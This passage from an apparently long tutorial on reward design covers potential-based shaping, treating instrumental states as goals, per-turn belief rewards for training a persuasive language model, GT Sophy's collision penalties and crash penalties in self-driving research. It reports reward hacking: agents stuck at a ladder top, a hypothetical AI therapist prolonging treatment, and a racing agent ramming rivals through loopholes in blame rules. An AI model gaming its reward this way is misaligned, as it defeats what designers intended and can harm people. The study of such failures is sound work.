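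The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget. If the designer gives a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, each lap earns a surplus of about 0.003, because the penalty comes last and discounting shrinks it. That is too little to matter here, but if the potentials were ten times as large, circling would be nearly as good as the best policy, and if they were slightly larger still, it would again be the best policy.

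Designers also penalize lost progress without using the exact formula. For example, the Gran Turismo racing agent in the next section has a passing reward that is positive when the agent gains on an opponent and negative when it falls back.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The cancellation in the loop happens along every possible path. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Shaping adds this to its return:

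[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens to every other state between the first and the last. The sum collapses, or telescopes, to:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends at s_T and the potential there is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true if the task never ends, provided that the potentials have a finite limit, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so a policy that was better than another before shaping is still better by the same margin.

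In any state s, the Q-value of every action falls by Φ(s), so the action with the highest Q-value stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem also covers environments with random outcomes, because the cancellation holds on each path and therefore on average.

The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state and that γ in the shaping term equal the discount factor in the agent's objective. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach the end of the episode. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* represents the end as a state that the agent never leaves, and the lecture notes *Inverse RL* exempt that state from the shaping formula when γ = 1.

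Nonzero potentials at terminal states, where an episode ends, can change which ending the agent prefers. Suppose an episode can end at an exit worth 0.5 or in a dead end that is worth nothing but is close to the goal. A designer who bases potentials on distance to the goal might give the exit 0.1 and the dead end 0.9. If these potentials still apply when the episode ends, and discounting is negligible, the exit yields 0.6 and the dead end 0.9, so the agent prefers the dead end. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes the problem.

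The same rule explains the effect, described in the first section, of adding a constant k to every reward. If every non-terminal state has potential −k/(1 − γ), the shaping term is k at each step until the last. The terminal state has zero potential, so the shaping term on the last step must be k/(1 − γ). A designer who simply adds k to every reward leaves out this larger final term.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any added term that is not a potential difference changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward. *Inverse RL* notes that this result assumes the environment's transitions could be anything. In a known environment such a term may do no harm, and Ubisoft's agents did learn to score with ordinary checkpoint rewards.

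Shaping with potentials can still make learning much faster or slower. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent that receives these rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which saves time if it is good and otherwise has to be corrected through experience.

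This protection is a drawback for designers who want a particular style of behaviour, because potential-based shaping can help an agent find the best policy for the original reward but cannot make it prefer a different one. If Ubisoft had penalised its agents for coming down from the wall, they would have had no reason to stay there, but also no reason to use the wall more than winning required.

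### Treating a means as an end

The ideal potential for a state is its value, the return the agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. But using the same values as a plain reward for being in a state can be disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish final goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function conflates the two when it rewards a state because good things tend to follow from it.

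Their example again has three states, but the task never ends and the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step:

- In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.
- A successful attempt leads to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- Moving on leads to the goal, where the agent receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

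With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step, the best possible result. A designer who knows that the stepping stone leads to the goal might raise the stepping stone's reward from −1 to +1, a hundredth of the reward at the goal. Staying on the stepping stone then earns 1 per step, while moving on earns 0.99. The agent therefore stays forever and averages −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible result.

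Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment, defining the faulty reward as a weighted mixture of each state's true reward and its value. For any fixed weight on value, however small, the agent gets stuck on the stepping stone if M is large enough and ε is small enough. If the bonus were a potential difference instead, staying put would earn nothing extra.

The mistake is so damaging because the agent can stay at the stepping stone indefinitely, collecting a small reward, but can't often reach the goal, where the reward is large. Roller Champions is partly similar, since scoring a goal takes a long time and ends the episode, while the player with the ball can keep skating on the wall.

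Designers can make this mistake without writing a bonus. Some systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that people choose the clip with the higher immediate reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues show that if people do this when comparing single steps, and the comparisons link all the states, a standard learning method recovers the states' values (plus a constant) and treats them as rewards.

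In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward function gave a high reward for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and all further reward.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns a reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist earns more reward by repeating this short exercise than by moving on to longer ones. The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state environment. Cases like the ladder and the bicycle provide the evidence that the problem is common.

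### Paying a language model to change a listener's belief

A language model in a long conversation has much the same difficulty as an agent that must pass several checkpoints, because a reward at the end gives little information about which reply helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, added a reward after each reply for changing the listener's belief.

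Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was trained to persuade a larger model playing a character with hidden reasons to resist. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop. A conversation could end in full acceptance, conditional acceptance, rejection or no decision.

After each turn, Liu and colleagues asked the listener three yes-or-no questions on a copy of the conversation that the persuader never saw. The questions were whether the persuader understood the listener's worries, whether it was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and the average of the three is the belief B, which lies between −1 and 1. The payment for turn t is half the change:

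(B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

Liu and colleagues rewarded the change in the listener's belief because rewarding its level would credit the persuader for openness it had not created. Over a conversation, the rewards telescope to (B_T − B₀)/2, where B₀ is the belief at the start and B_T the belief at the end. The total is therefore between −1 and 1 however long the conversation lasts, and the persuader gains nothing by repeatedly lowering and raising the listener's belief.

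This is nearly potential-based shaping, but it breaks the rule about terminal states. To preserve the best policy, the last turn would have to subtract B_T/2 so that every ending had a potential of zero. It doesn't, so a conversation that ends with a higher belief earns more, whatever the listener decided. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on outcome rewards to limit the effect. Full acceptance earns 3, conditional acceptance 1, no decision −1 and rejection −3, and a separate judge model adds between −2 and 2 for the persuader's strategy. The belief rewards are multiplied by a weight λ, normally 0.5.

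Following the rule would have removed most of the payments' purpose. The training method credits each reply with the belief payments from that turn onwards, which add up to λ(B_T − B_(t−1))/2. Without the final belief, that sum would be −λB_(t−1)/2. The listener's earlier belief fixes this number before the persuader replies, so it gives the persuader no reason to favour one reply over another.

Liu and colleagues trained the same model with different parts of the reward and tested each version on 120 new scenarios:

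| Training reward | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Outcome | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Outcome and judge | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Belief changes | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| All three, λ = 0.5 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| All three, λ = 1 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 28.3% | 7.5% |

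The model trained only on belief changes often stopped just short of a commitment. It got more conditional acceptances than any other version in the table and fewer full acceptances than any other trained version, because its reward was almost the same for both. At λ = 0.5, the reward averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance, 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance and 0.173 in those with no decision. A listener who accepts with a condition has already changed its belief almost completely, so moving it to full acceptance added only 0.018, compared with 2 under the outcome reward.

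Combined with the outcome rewards at λ = 0.5, the belief rewards mostly turned undecided conversations into full acceptances. One reason is that the method, adapted from group-relative training, compares four attempts at the same scenario, so the model learns nothing when all four get the same reward. This happened in 21% of groups without belief rewards, and adding them made the rewards differ in most of these groups. The length penalty in the first section also made rewards differ in such groups, but there the model learned to give short wrong answers.

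Doubling λ to 1 undid the gain in full acceptances, which fell from 52.5% to 30.0%, even though listeners' final belief was as high as before, at 0.67 on average. Each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large for 120 conversations.

The reward values alone don't explain that drop. Even at λ = 1, the belief bonuses in two conversations with the same start can differ by at most 1, so if the judge scores them equally, full acceptance still gets a higher reward than conditional acceptance. But the training method divides the outcome rewards, and not the belief bonuses, by their standard deviation within each group. According to Liu and colleagues, this roughly triples the relative influence of the belief bonuses, which made up 15.6% of the training signal at λ = 0.5 and 27.1% at λ = 1.

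The method also subtracts the group's average belief reward from each turn's belief reward. When belief is generally rising, this acts as a per-turn penalty, because each extra turn brings another deduction. This may partly explain why conversations averaged 5.7 turns at λ = 0.5 and 6.0 at λ = 1, compared with 7.1 without belief rewards.

Liu and colleagues classified 5,108 of the persuaders' replies. Replies that spelled out who would do what, and by when, had the strongest association with full acceptance, with a probability 16.4 percentage points higher, but they received the lowest belief rewards. Open questions about the listener's concerns received the highest belief rewards but had no significant association with acceptance. Of the three weights tested (λ = 0, 0.5 and 1), λ = 1 had the highest acceptance rate during training, but its best result on the new scenarios was the lowest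 of the three.

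## Collision penalties and driving style in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sport is a realistic racing simulator for the PlayStation 4. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to race against the game's best players. In July 2021, four GT Sophy cars lost a team event to four of these players, 86 points to 70. GT Sophy won the rematch in October, 104 to 52.

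Teaching GT Sophy to race fairly was harder than teaching it to drive fast. Racing rules are ambiguous and tolerate some accidental contact, and judges called stewards consider the context of each incident when deciding whether a driver deserves a penalty. The game signalled when GT Sophy's car touched another, but not who was to blame. Sony's researchers tried several ways of penalising contact, which produced drivers that ranged from timid to aggressive.

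### Eight reward terms

GT Sophy chose its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second. After each choice it received a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Each metre gained along the centre line, while on the course |
| Off-course penalty | Time with three or more tyres out of bounds, multiplied by speed squared |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared |
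| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres slipping in a different direction from where they point |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained or lost relative to each nearby opponent |
| Any-collision penalty | Any contact with another car |
| Rear-end penalty | Hitting a car in front, multiplied by the squared difference in velocity |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or any collision in a curve unless an opponent hit the agent from behind |

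The researchers tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the Le Mans 24-hour race, they added the unsporting-collision penalty, dropped the tyre-slip penalty and made the off-course penalty proportional to speed rather than to its square.

Because progress is in metres, every other weight is a price in metres of track. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, give the weights for a later Sony agent with a similar reward. With speeds in metres per second, they come to:

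| Event | Value in metres of progress |
|---|---|
| Gaining one metre on a nearby opponent | +3 |
| Any contact with another car | −6 |
| Extra penalty for contact at a speed difference of 5 m/s | −12.5 |
| Driving one metre off the course | −10 |
| Scraping along a barrier for one metre | −20 |

The penalty for a light touch is very small, equal to the reward for driving six metres, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 70 metres per second (about 250 km/h). The passing bonus applies to opponents up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. A complete pass through that range earns 180, which equals the penalty for thirty light touches.

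Both agents had a discount factor of 0.9896, so a steady reward adds up to about 96 times its value per decision (1/(1 − 0.9896)). At ten decisions a second, this gives a horizon of roughly ten seconds. A reward ten seconds away counts for about a third of its value, and one a lap away counts for almost nothing. GT Sophy had no reward for winning, and a bonus at the finish line would have affected its driving only in the last moments of a race.

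When Wurman and colleagues replaced the progress reward with a simpler one, a fixed cost per step, the agent never learned to complete a lap of the Maggiore track, probably because of the short horizon. A good lap there takes about 1,140 decisions. At the start line, the prospect of finishing and ending the step cost would improve the return by less than 0.001%, so the agent would get almost the same return for driving well as for not driving at all.

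As one would expect, removing the off-course penalty reduced the share of laps within the course limits, from 98% to 90%. But it also slowed the average lap from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, so the penalty had helped the agent learn to drive fast as well as stay within the rules.

### Paying the agent to overtake

With the progress reward and no passing bonus, the agent learned to follow any opponent that was fast enough. It earned nearly as much reward behind the other car as in front of it, without risking a crash.

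Suppose the agent is following a car at 70 metres per second and could drive at 71 if it got past. Following is worth about 673 metres of discounted progress, and a clean pass is worth about 683. If a crash stops the car and earns it no progress, overtaking is better only when the chance of a crash is below 1.4%.

A passing bonus with a weight of 3 adds about 29 to the value of a clean pass and subtracts up to 120 after a crash, as the opponent drives out of range. The crash risk at which passing and staying behind are worth the same rises to about 4.6%, so the agent should now attempt many passes it would previously have avoided.

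Wurman and colleagues tested the passing bonus in four-against-four team races, in which the eight finishing positions are worth 39 points in total and 19.5 is a tie. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents trained with the full reward averaged 19.73 points. Agents trained without the passing bonus averaged 14.88, the lowest score among the training changes compared, which also included removing the special practice for overtaking in another car's slipstream.

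The passing bonus turns negative when an opponent gains ground on the agent, so the loss from dropping back and the gain from catching up nearly cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Otherwise, an agent could drop back 20 metres, catch up again and collect a reward of 60 each time, much as the bicycle in the previous section collected rewards by riding in circles. The negative bonus also gives the agent a reason to defend its position when another car tries to pass.

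The passing reward does not encourage patience. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, J. Christian Gerdes, who has worked on full-scale automated race cars, noted that three GT Sophy cars in one of the July races fell back from the field while running close together. Gerdes suspected that mistimed attempts to pass were the cause, and argued that an experienced driver would often follow for a while and prepare a pass over several corners, but that the reward covers too short a time to teach this.

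Wurman and colleagues acknowledge similar weaknesses in the finished agent. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the opponent enough room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, where a human might wait. Both habits could result from a ten-second horizon or from a lack of practice against opponents who exploit them.

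### Who should pay for a collision

Sony's first tests against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, used a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent was sometimes too cautious. It braked near other cars and gave way when they approached, which human opponents could easily have exploited.

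To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. This is a partial inaction trap, since the agent still pursued the reward for progress, but only on an empty track.

By a rough calculation, an agent that waits for five seconds instead of driving at 70 metres per second loses about 274 metres of discounted progress. If staying in traffic carries a 10% chance of one collision, waiting is better once the collision penalty exceeds about 2,740 metres. With a penalty of 6, waiting would never be worthwhile.

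The researchers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. With every version of the rules, the agent learned to hit opponents without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues report that the more closely they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the agent seemed to stewards and test drivers.

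Just over a week before the July event, Sony tested its latest agents against Polyphony Digital's drivers. The agents rammed other cars out of the way and blocked any that tried to pass. The drivers said stewards would disqualify the agents.

A fault-based rule leaves some collisions unpenalised, and the passing bonus gives the agent an incentive to cause them. With the weights Lee and colleagues give, pushing a rival back by 20 metres adds 60 to the agent's reward. An agent that tries millions of manoeuvres is likely to find one that gains ground and falls just outside the rule. A penalty for any contact leaves no such exception, because it depends only on whether the cars touched. If the agent loses 6 at every decision while in contact, a one-second push subtracts 60 and cancels the gain.

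In the final week the researchers combined the two approaches. They used a small penalty for any collision, a larger one for rear-ending another car at speed and, at Sarthe, a third for other clear offences. The small penalty closed the loopholes, while the others punished bad driving without making the agent avoid every nearby car. A single large penalty could not replace them at Sarthe, where raising the penalty for any collision had made the agent very timid.

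The resulting drivers were competitive and mostly clean. In the July event, GT Sophy's team received two collision penalties and a warning, and the human team received one penalty. At Sarthe in October, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. In a later version, Sony kept the combination of a penalty that depends on an estimate of fault and a penalty for any collision. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists that version's full reward.

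The researchers also changed the algorithm's settings in the same week and picked the best of a new batch of agents, so this history cannot isolate the effect of the penalties. Wurman and colleagues got better evidence from an ablation, in which they removed first the any-collision penalty and then all the collision penalties. They raced each version ten times at Sarthe against copies of the October agent and counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that might earn a penalty in a race. The agents became notably more aggressive with each removal, and test drivers and stewards considered both altered versions much too unsporting.

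### The same reward with different opponents

Another of Sony's experiments kept the reward fixed and changed the cars that the agent met in training. The researchers trained five agents from scratch with each of three sets of opponents, then raced them against the October version of GT Sophy:

| Opponents in training | Resulting driver |
|---|---|
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Highest team scores and fewest questionable collisions |
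| Only the game's built-in drivers | Middling team scores and many collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Avoided other cars and was not very competitive |

These differences in style resemble those that Sony got by changing the collision penalty, and a simple calculation suggests why. The expected penalty for driving close to another car is the collision penalty multiplied by the chance of contact. Suppose driving close gains the agent 2 metres and the collision penalty is equivalent to 6 metres. Driving close is then better than keeping back only if the chance of contact is below one in three. If aggressive opponents raise that chance from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty rises from 0.6 to 3 metres, the same as if the designer had raised the collision penalty from 6 to 30 metres and the chance had stayed at 10%.

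Agents that trained only against the built-in drivers never learned to handle other opponents, because the built-in drivers behave too much alike. Their collisions in races against GT Sophy may reflect a lack of skill as much as a willingness to hit other cars, although Wurman and colleagues describe the agents as too aggressive.

Practising against copies of itself was not enough for GT Sophy either. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only its own copies can run into the back of the human's car. The researchers therefore chose a mixture of opponents by hand.

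An agent's skill and perception also affect how likely it is to collide, and Sony credits them with making the any-collision penalty usable. One early design used up to two dozen virtual rays, each measuring the distance to the nearest car in its path. The rays left blind spots and did not directly measure opponents' speed. The final design gave the agent a list of the cars ahead and another of those behind, with each car's position, velocity and acceleration. The researchers also used larger networks and had the agent practise difficult situations throughout training.

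In the first tests, the collision penalty discouraged close racing because the agent could not race closely without accidents. An agent that can drive alongside another car without touching it rarely incurs the penalty, so the penalty does little to discourage it from racing closely. Better perception, skill and training opponents also contributed to the improvement between the early and final agents, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of it came from the two extra penalties.

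Lee and colleagues' agent received camera images but not the exact positions of the other cars. At Sarthe, it spent more time in contact with them than a version of GT Sophy did. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to GT Sophy's more precise information at the crowded first corner.

Finally, people chose which policies raced. A policy keeps changing even after its average performance stops improving, so a version saved later may be slightly better at overtaking on a straight and slightly worse in a tight corner. Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the course. They tested the remaining ones on particular skills, and a committee studied the scores and videos. The best candidates raced one another and then human test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final decision.

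Even with this process, the researchers needed two policies for the October race at Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill and reach a tight chicane almost together. They tried many variations of the reward to get the agent through the chicane acceptably, and used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and dropped to last place, but it recovered to win.

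An anonymous referee in the *Peer Review File* objected that GT Sophy owed its success to "plenty of human guidance" in the reward, the opponents and the choice of policy. Wurman and colleagues replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had a precise definition of sportsmanship and the agent would face people who drove differently from its training opponents. Both are right, which is a good reason not to assume that the published reward function is enough to produce GT Sophy's behaviour.

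### Styles from two weights

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) records GT Sophy's release in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, its permanent addition to the game that November and a third version in December 2025. Players may want opponents with different driving styles, so controlling style could matter commercially as well as for research.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) produced aggressive and timid drivers by changing only two reward weights. One weight set the reward for gaining ground on opponents, and the other set the penalty for collisions, which was based on the squared difference in speed. Experts watched 79 recorded races and ranked groups of them from most aggressive to most timid. A learning method then found weights that reproduced the rankings.

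| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Behaviour compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 | More collisions and more trips off the track |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions, trips off the track and attempts to overtake, and a worse final place |

Muslimani and colleagues trained six agents for each learned style and tested them in 552 cars. Each race lasted three laps at Sarthe, and the agent started last behind 19 built-in drivers. The aggressive agents attempted far more passes than the timid ones and finished in better positions. But they did not attempt significantly more passes or finish significantly higher than the default agents, even though their overtaking weight was more than five times as large. Heavy contact can spin a car round, and cutting corners can put it on slippery ground, so aggression may have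 lost about as much time as it gained.

The experiment changed both weights at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. In each style, one weight fell to zero or nearly zero, which a later section explains. Muslimani and colleagues picked the policies from each training run that scored best on the intended style, such as those with the most collisions when they wanted aggression. They applied the same rule to the default reward, so the comparison is fair, but the policies compared are unusually aggressive or unusually timid examples from each run.

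Another experiment changed only the weight on progress, with each car driving alone. The average lap took 276.0 seconds at the default weight of 1, 277.7 seconds at 0.5 and 270.7 seconds at 7. At a weight of 7, the penalties for mistakes were also smaller relative to the reward for progress. The learning algorithm, the same one that trained GT Sophy, adds a small bonus for varied actions during training. That bonus counts for less when the other rewards are larger, which may account for part of the gain.

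Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the whole reward function. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the data available from the game and the goal of winning races while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". The model wrote several reward functions, and the researchers trained an agent with each of the most promising ones. A second model compared the agents, and a person commented on the best ones before the next round.

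After four rounds, Ma and colleagues tested the final agents against 19 built-in drivers. They disqualified any agent that spent more time in contact with other cars, or more time off the course, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten runs of their method produced an agent within these limits, and three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model provided the comments instead of a person, only three runs produced an agent within the limits, and one beat GT Sophy.

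The language model used fairly conventional reward terms. All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues examined had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track. The weights seemed to matter more, so the researchers adjusted the weights in the reward functions from two unsuccessful runs to agree with the best reward function. On a set of recorded drives, the adjusted rewards were almost perfectly correlated with those from the best function.

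They then trained new agents with the adjusted weights. One agent improved, while the other finished in better positions but collided more and did not match the agent trained with the original good reward. Two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on recorded races and still produce different drivers, because a new agent may reach situations that the recordings don't contain, where small disagreements between the reward functions can affect what it learns.

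## What crash penalties in self-driving research imply, and how designers choose them

In a racing game, the penalty for a light touch between two cars can reasonably equal the reward for six metres of progress. Self-driving researchers write the same kind of reward function, a sum of terms for progress, speed and collisions, for a task in which a crash can kill someone. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) calculated how much risk these functions would lead an agent to take. They reviewed 19 papers, including every relevant one that they found at a top robotics or machine-learning venue, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they contacted the other research teams for the missing details.

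Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. Five test for definite faults: shaping that may change the best policy, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes, and outcomes that the reward leaves out. The other three test for warning signs: two terms that measure the same thing, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. The ranking and risk checks apply directly to crashes, and a designer can do both with arithmetic before training.

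### A crash against a parked car

For the ranking check, the designer picks two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and adds up the rewards for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The parked car should have the higher return. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* includes a small example of a function that fails this check. It gives 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, so four steps followed by a crash return 3, while parking returns 0.

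Nine of the ten papers allowed this calculation. In the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA simulator's own benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
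| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

These estimates ignore discounting and depend on assumptions about speed and trip length. For the LeTS-Drive crash, the appendix lists −515.71, but the reward function as Knox and colleagues define it gives −2,342, and only the second figure is consistent with the results that follow.

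Only the first two functions pass. The other seven give a higher return for a drive that is certain to end in a crash than for staying parked. One of those seven comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The seven reward functions fail for different reasons. In the CARLA benchmark, the car gains 1 for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 for total damage, which is equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The highway function has a crash penalty of 10, but a car at top speed gains 1 per video frame, so it recovers that amount in a third of a second. The function with a motion planner subtracts 50 for a crash and 50 for running out of time, and a stationary car loses thousands more for being below its target speed.

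A function that fails this check won't necessarily train a car to crash. In all seven, arriving safely returns at least twice as much as crashing halfway, so a car still has a reason to avoid a crash when it can. But none of the seven gives the car a reason to decline a drive, however dangerous it is.

### How many kilometres per crash

A reward function can rank the three outcomes correctly and still favour driving that is far too risky. In another of Knox's examples, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest has an average return of 4, so driving scores higher than parking even at a crash rate few people would accept.

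The indifference point is the success rate p at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. The trip that ends in a crash also covers half its distance, so the car drives 5.5 trip lengths per crash. If each trip is 10 km, that is 55 km. Under this reward function, any car that crashes less than once per 55 km should drive.

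The same calculation works for any three returns in the right order:

Successful trips per crash = (parked − crash) / (arrive − parked)

Kilometres per crash = (successful trips per crash + 0.5) × trip length

For the intersection in the table, the first line gives 9.1/1.8, or about 5.1 successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is 0.11 km per crash. For LeTS-Drive, the indifference point is 25.1 successful drives of 40 metres per crash, or 1.02 km per crash.

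Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crash rates in the United States. Their least safe benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the usual rate for that age by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even under LeTS-Drive's, the most cautious, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable. That ratio implies that the teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km.

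Comparing by kilometres is slightly unfair to functions written for a single junction, because their trips are short. But even when counted by trips, a car that crashes on almost one crossing in six is acceptable under the intersection function.

A designer can also solve the formula for the penalty needed to require a given distance per crash. If 10 km trips return 10 each, requiring 2,000 km per crash takes a penalty of about 1,995 instead of 50, and that only matches the drunk teenager's crash rate.

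Researchers still use low penalties, at least for simulated traffic. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for a collision, and can keep driving afterwards. An agent that hits one car and then arrives has a return of 0.25, which is more than it would get by staying put.

Researchers sometimes want a simulation to include reckless drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each simulated driver a random crash weight between 0 and 1 so that the roads contain different kinds of driver. The penalty for a collision is the weight times (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a driver with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 in a collision, which is less than the 0.25 it earns at each waypoint. A driver with a weight of 1 loses 2, as much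 as it earns from eight waypoints.

### Why not simply raise the penalty?

A realistic crash penalty may teach an untrained agent not to move. Early in training, an agent crashes often, so if the penalty is large, it correctly learns that staying parked earns more reward than driving. It may then never get the practice it needs, much like the Gran Turismo agent that pulled over to let the other cars go by.

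If a successful trip returns 10 and parking returns 0, an agent that crashes on a fraction q of its trips should drive only if the crash penalty is below 10(1 − q)/q. That limit is 10 for an agent that crashes on half its trips, 90 for one that crashes on one trip in ten, and 990 for one that crashes on one in a hundred. A penalty of 2,000 would keep the car parked unless it crashed on fewer than one trip in 201.

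Knox and colleagues argue that a crash penalty low enough for a beginner is too low for a skilled driver, so no fixed penalty suits all of training. They suggest setting the true penalty based on the risk people accept, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. The temporarily reduced penalty is a form of shaping, and once it reaches its true value, the agent is training on the intended objective. A good starting policy could also help. If the penalty rises faster than the agent's skill, parking becomes the best choice again.

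Some recent systems raise the crash penalty during training. For example, *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) multiplies the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a growing factor, while the reward for progress gradually falls to zero.

*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) provides some evidence that schedules help in general. Saleem and Kim trained a car in the CARLA simulator in five stages, lengthening the routes and changing the reward weights at each stage. On the longest routes, the car reached the goal in all 20 test episodes. It succeeded in 55% when neither the routes nor the weights followed a schedule, and removing either schedule alone also lowered success. Because many weights changed at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of raising the crash penalty.

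A large penalty doesn't always stop an agent from moving. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an obstacle-avoidance task in which raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 10 reduced collisions from 6.5% to 1.0%. But only three of the ten agents trained with the larger penalty kept an average distance of more than 20 millimetres from the obstacle.

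Very large penalties also make returns hard for a network to predict. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the LeTS-Drive crash penalty, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), which is 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 metres per second. The other penalties are 4 or less per event, so the network has to output small numbers almost everywhere and very large ones just before a collision. The paper's solution is to predict the collision penalties separately from everything else and add the two predictions.

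Many training programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, which can shrink a crash penalty. Knox warns about a function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. If the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a collision gives only −1. A car that crashes on just under half its trips and reaches the goal on the rest should then still drive, because its expected reward is positive.

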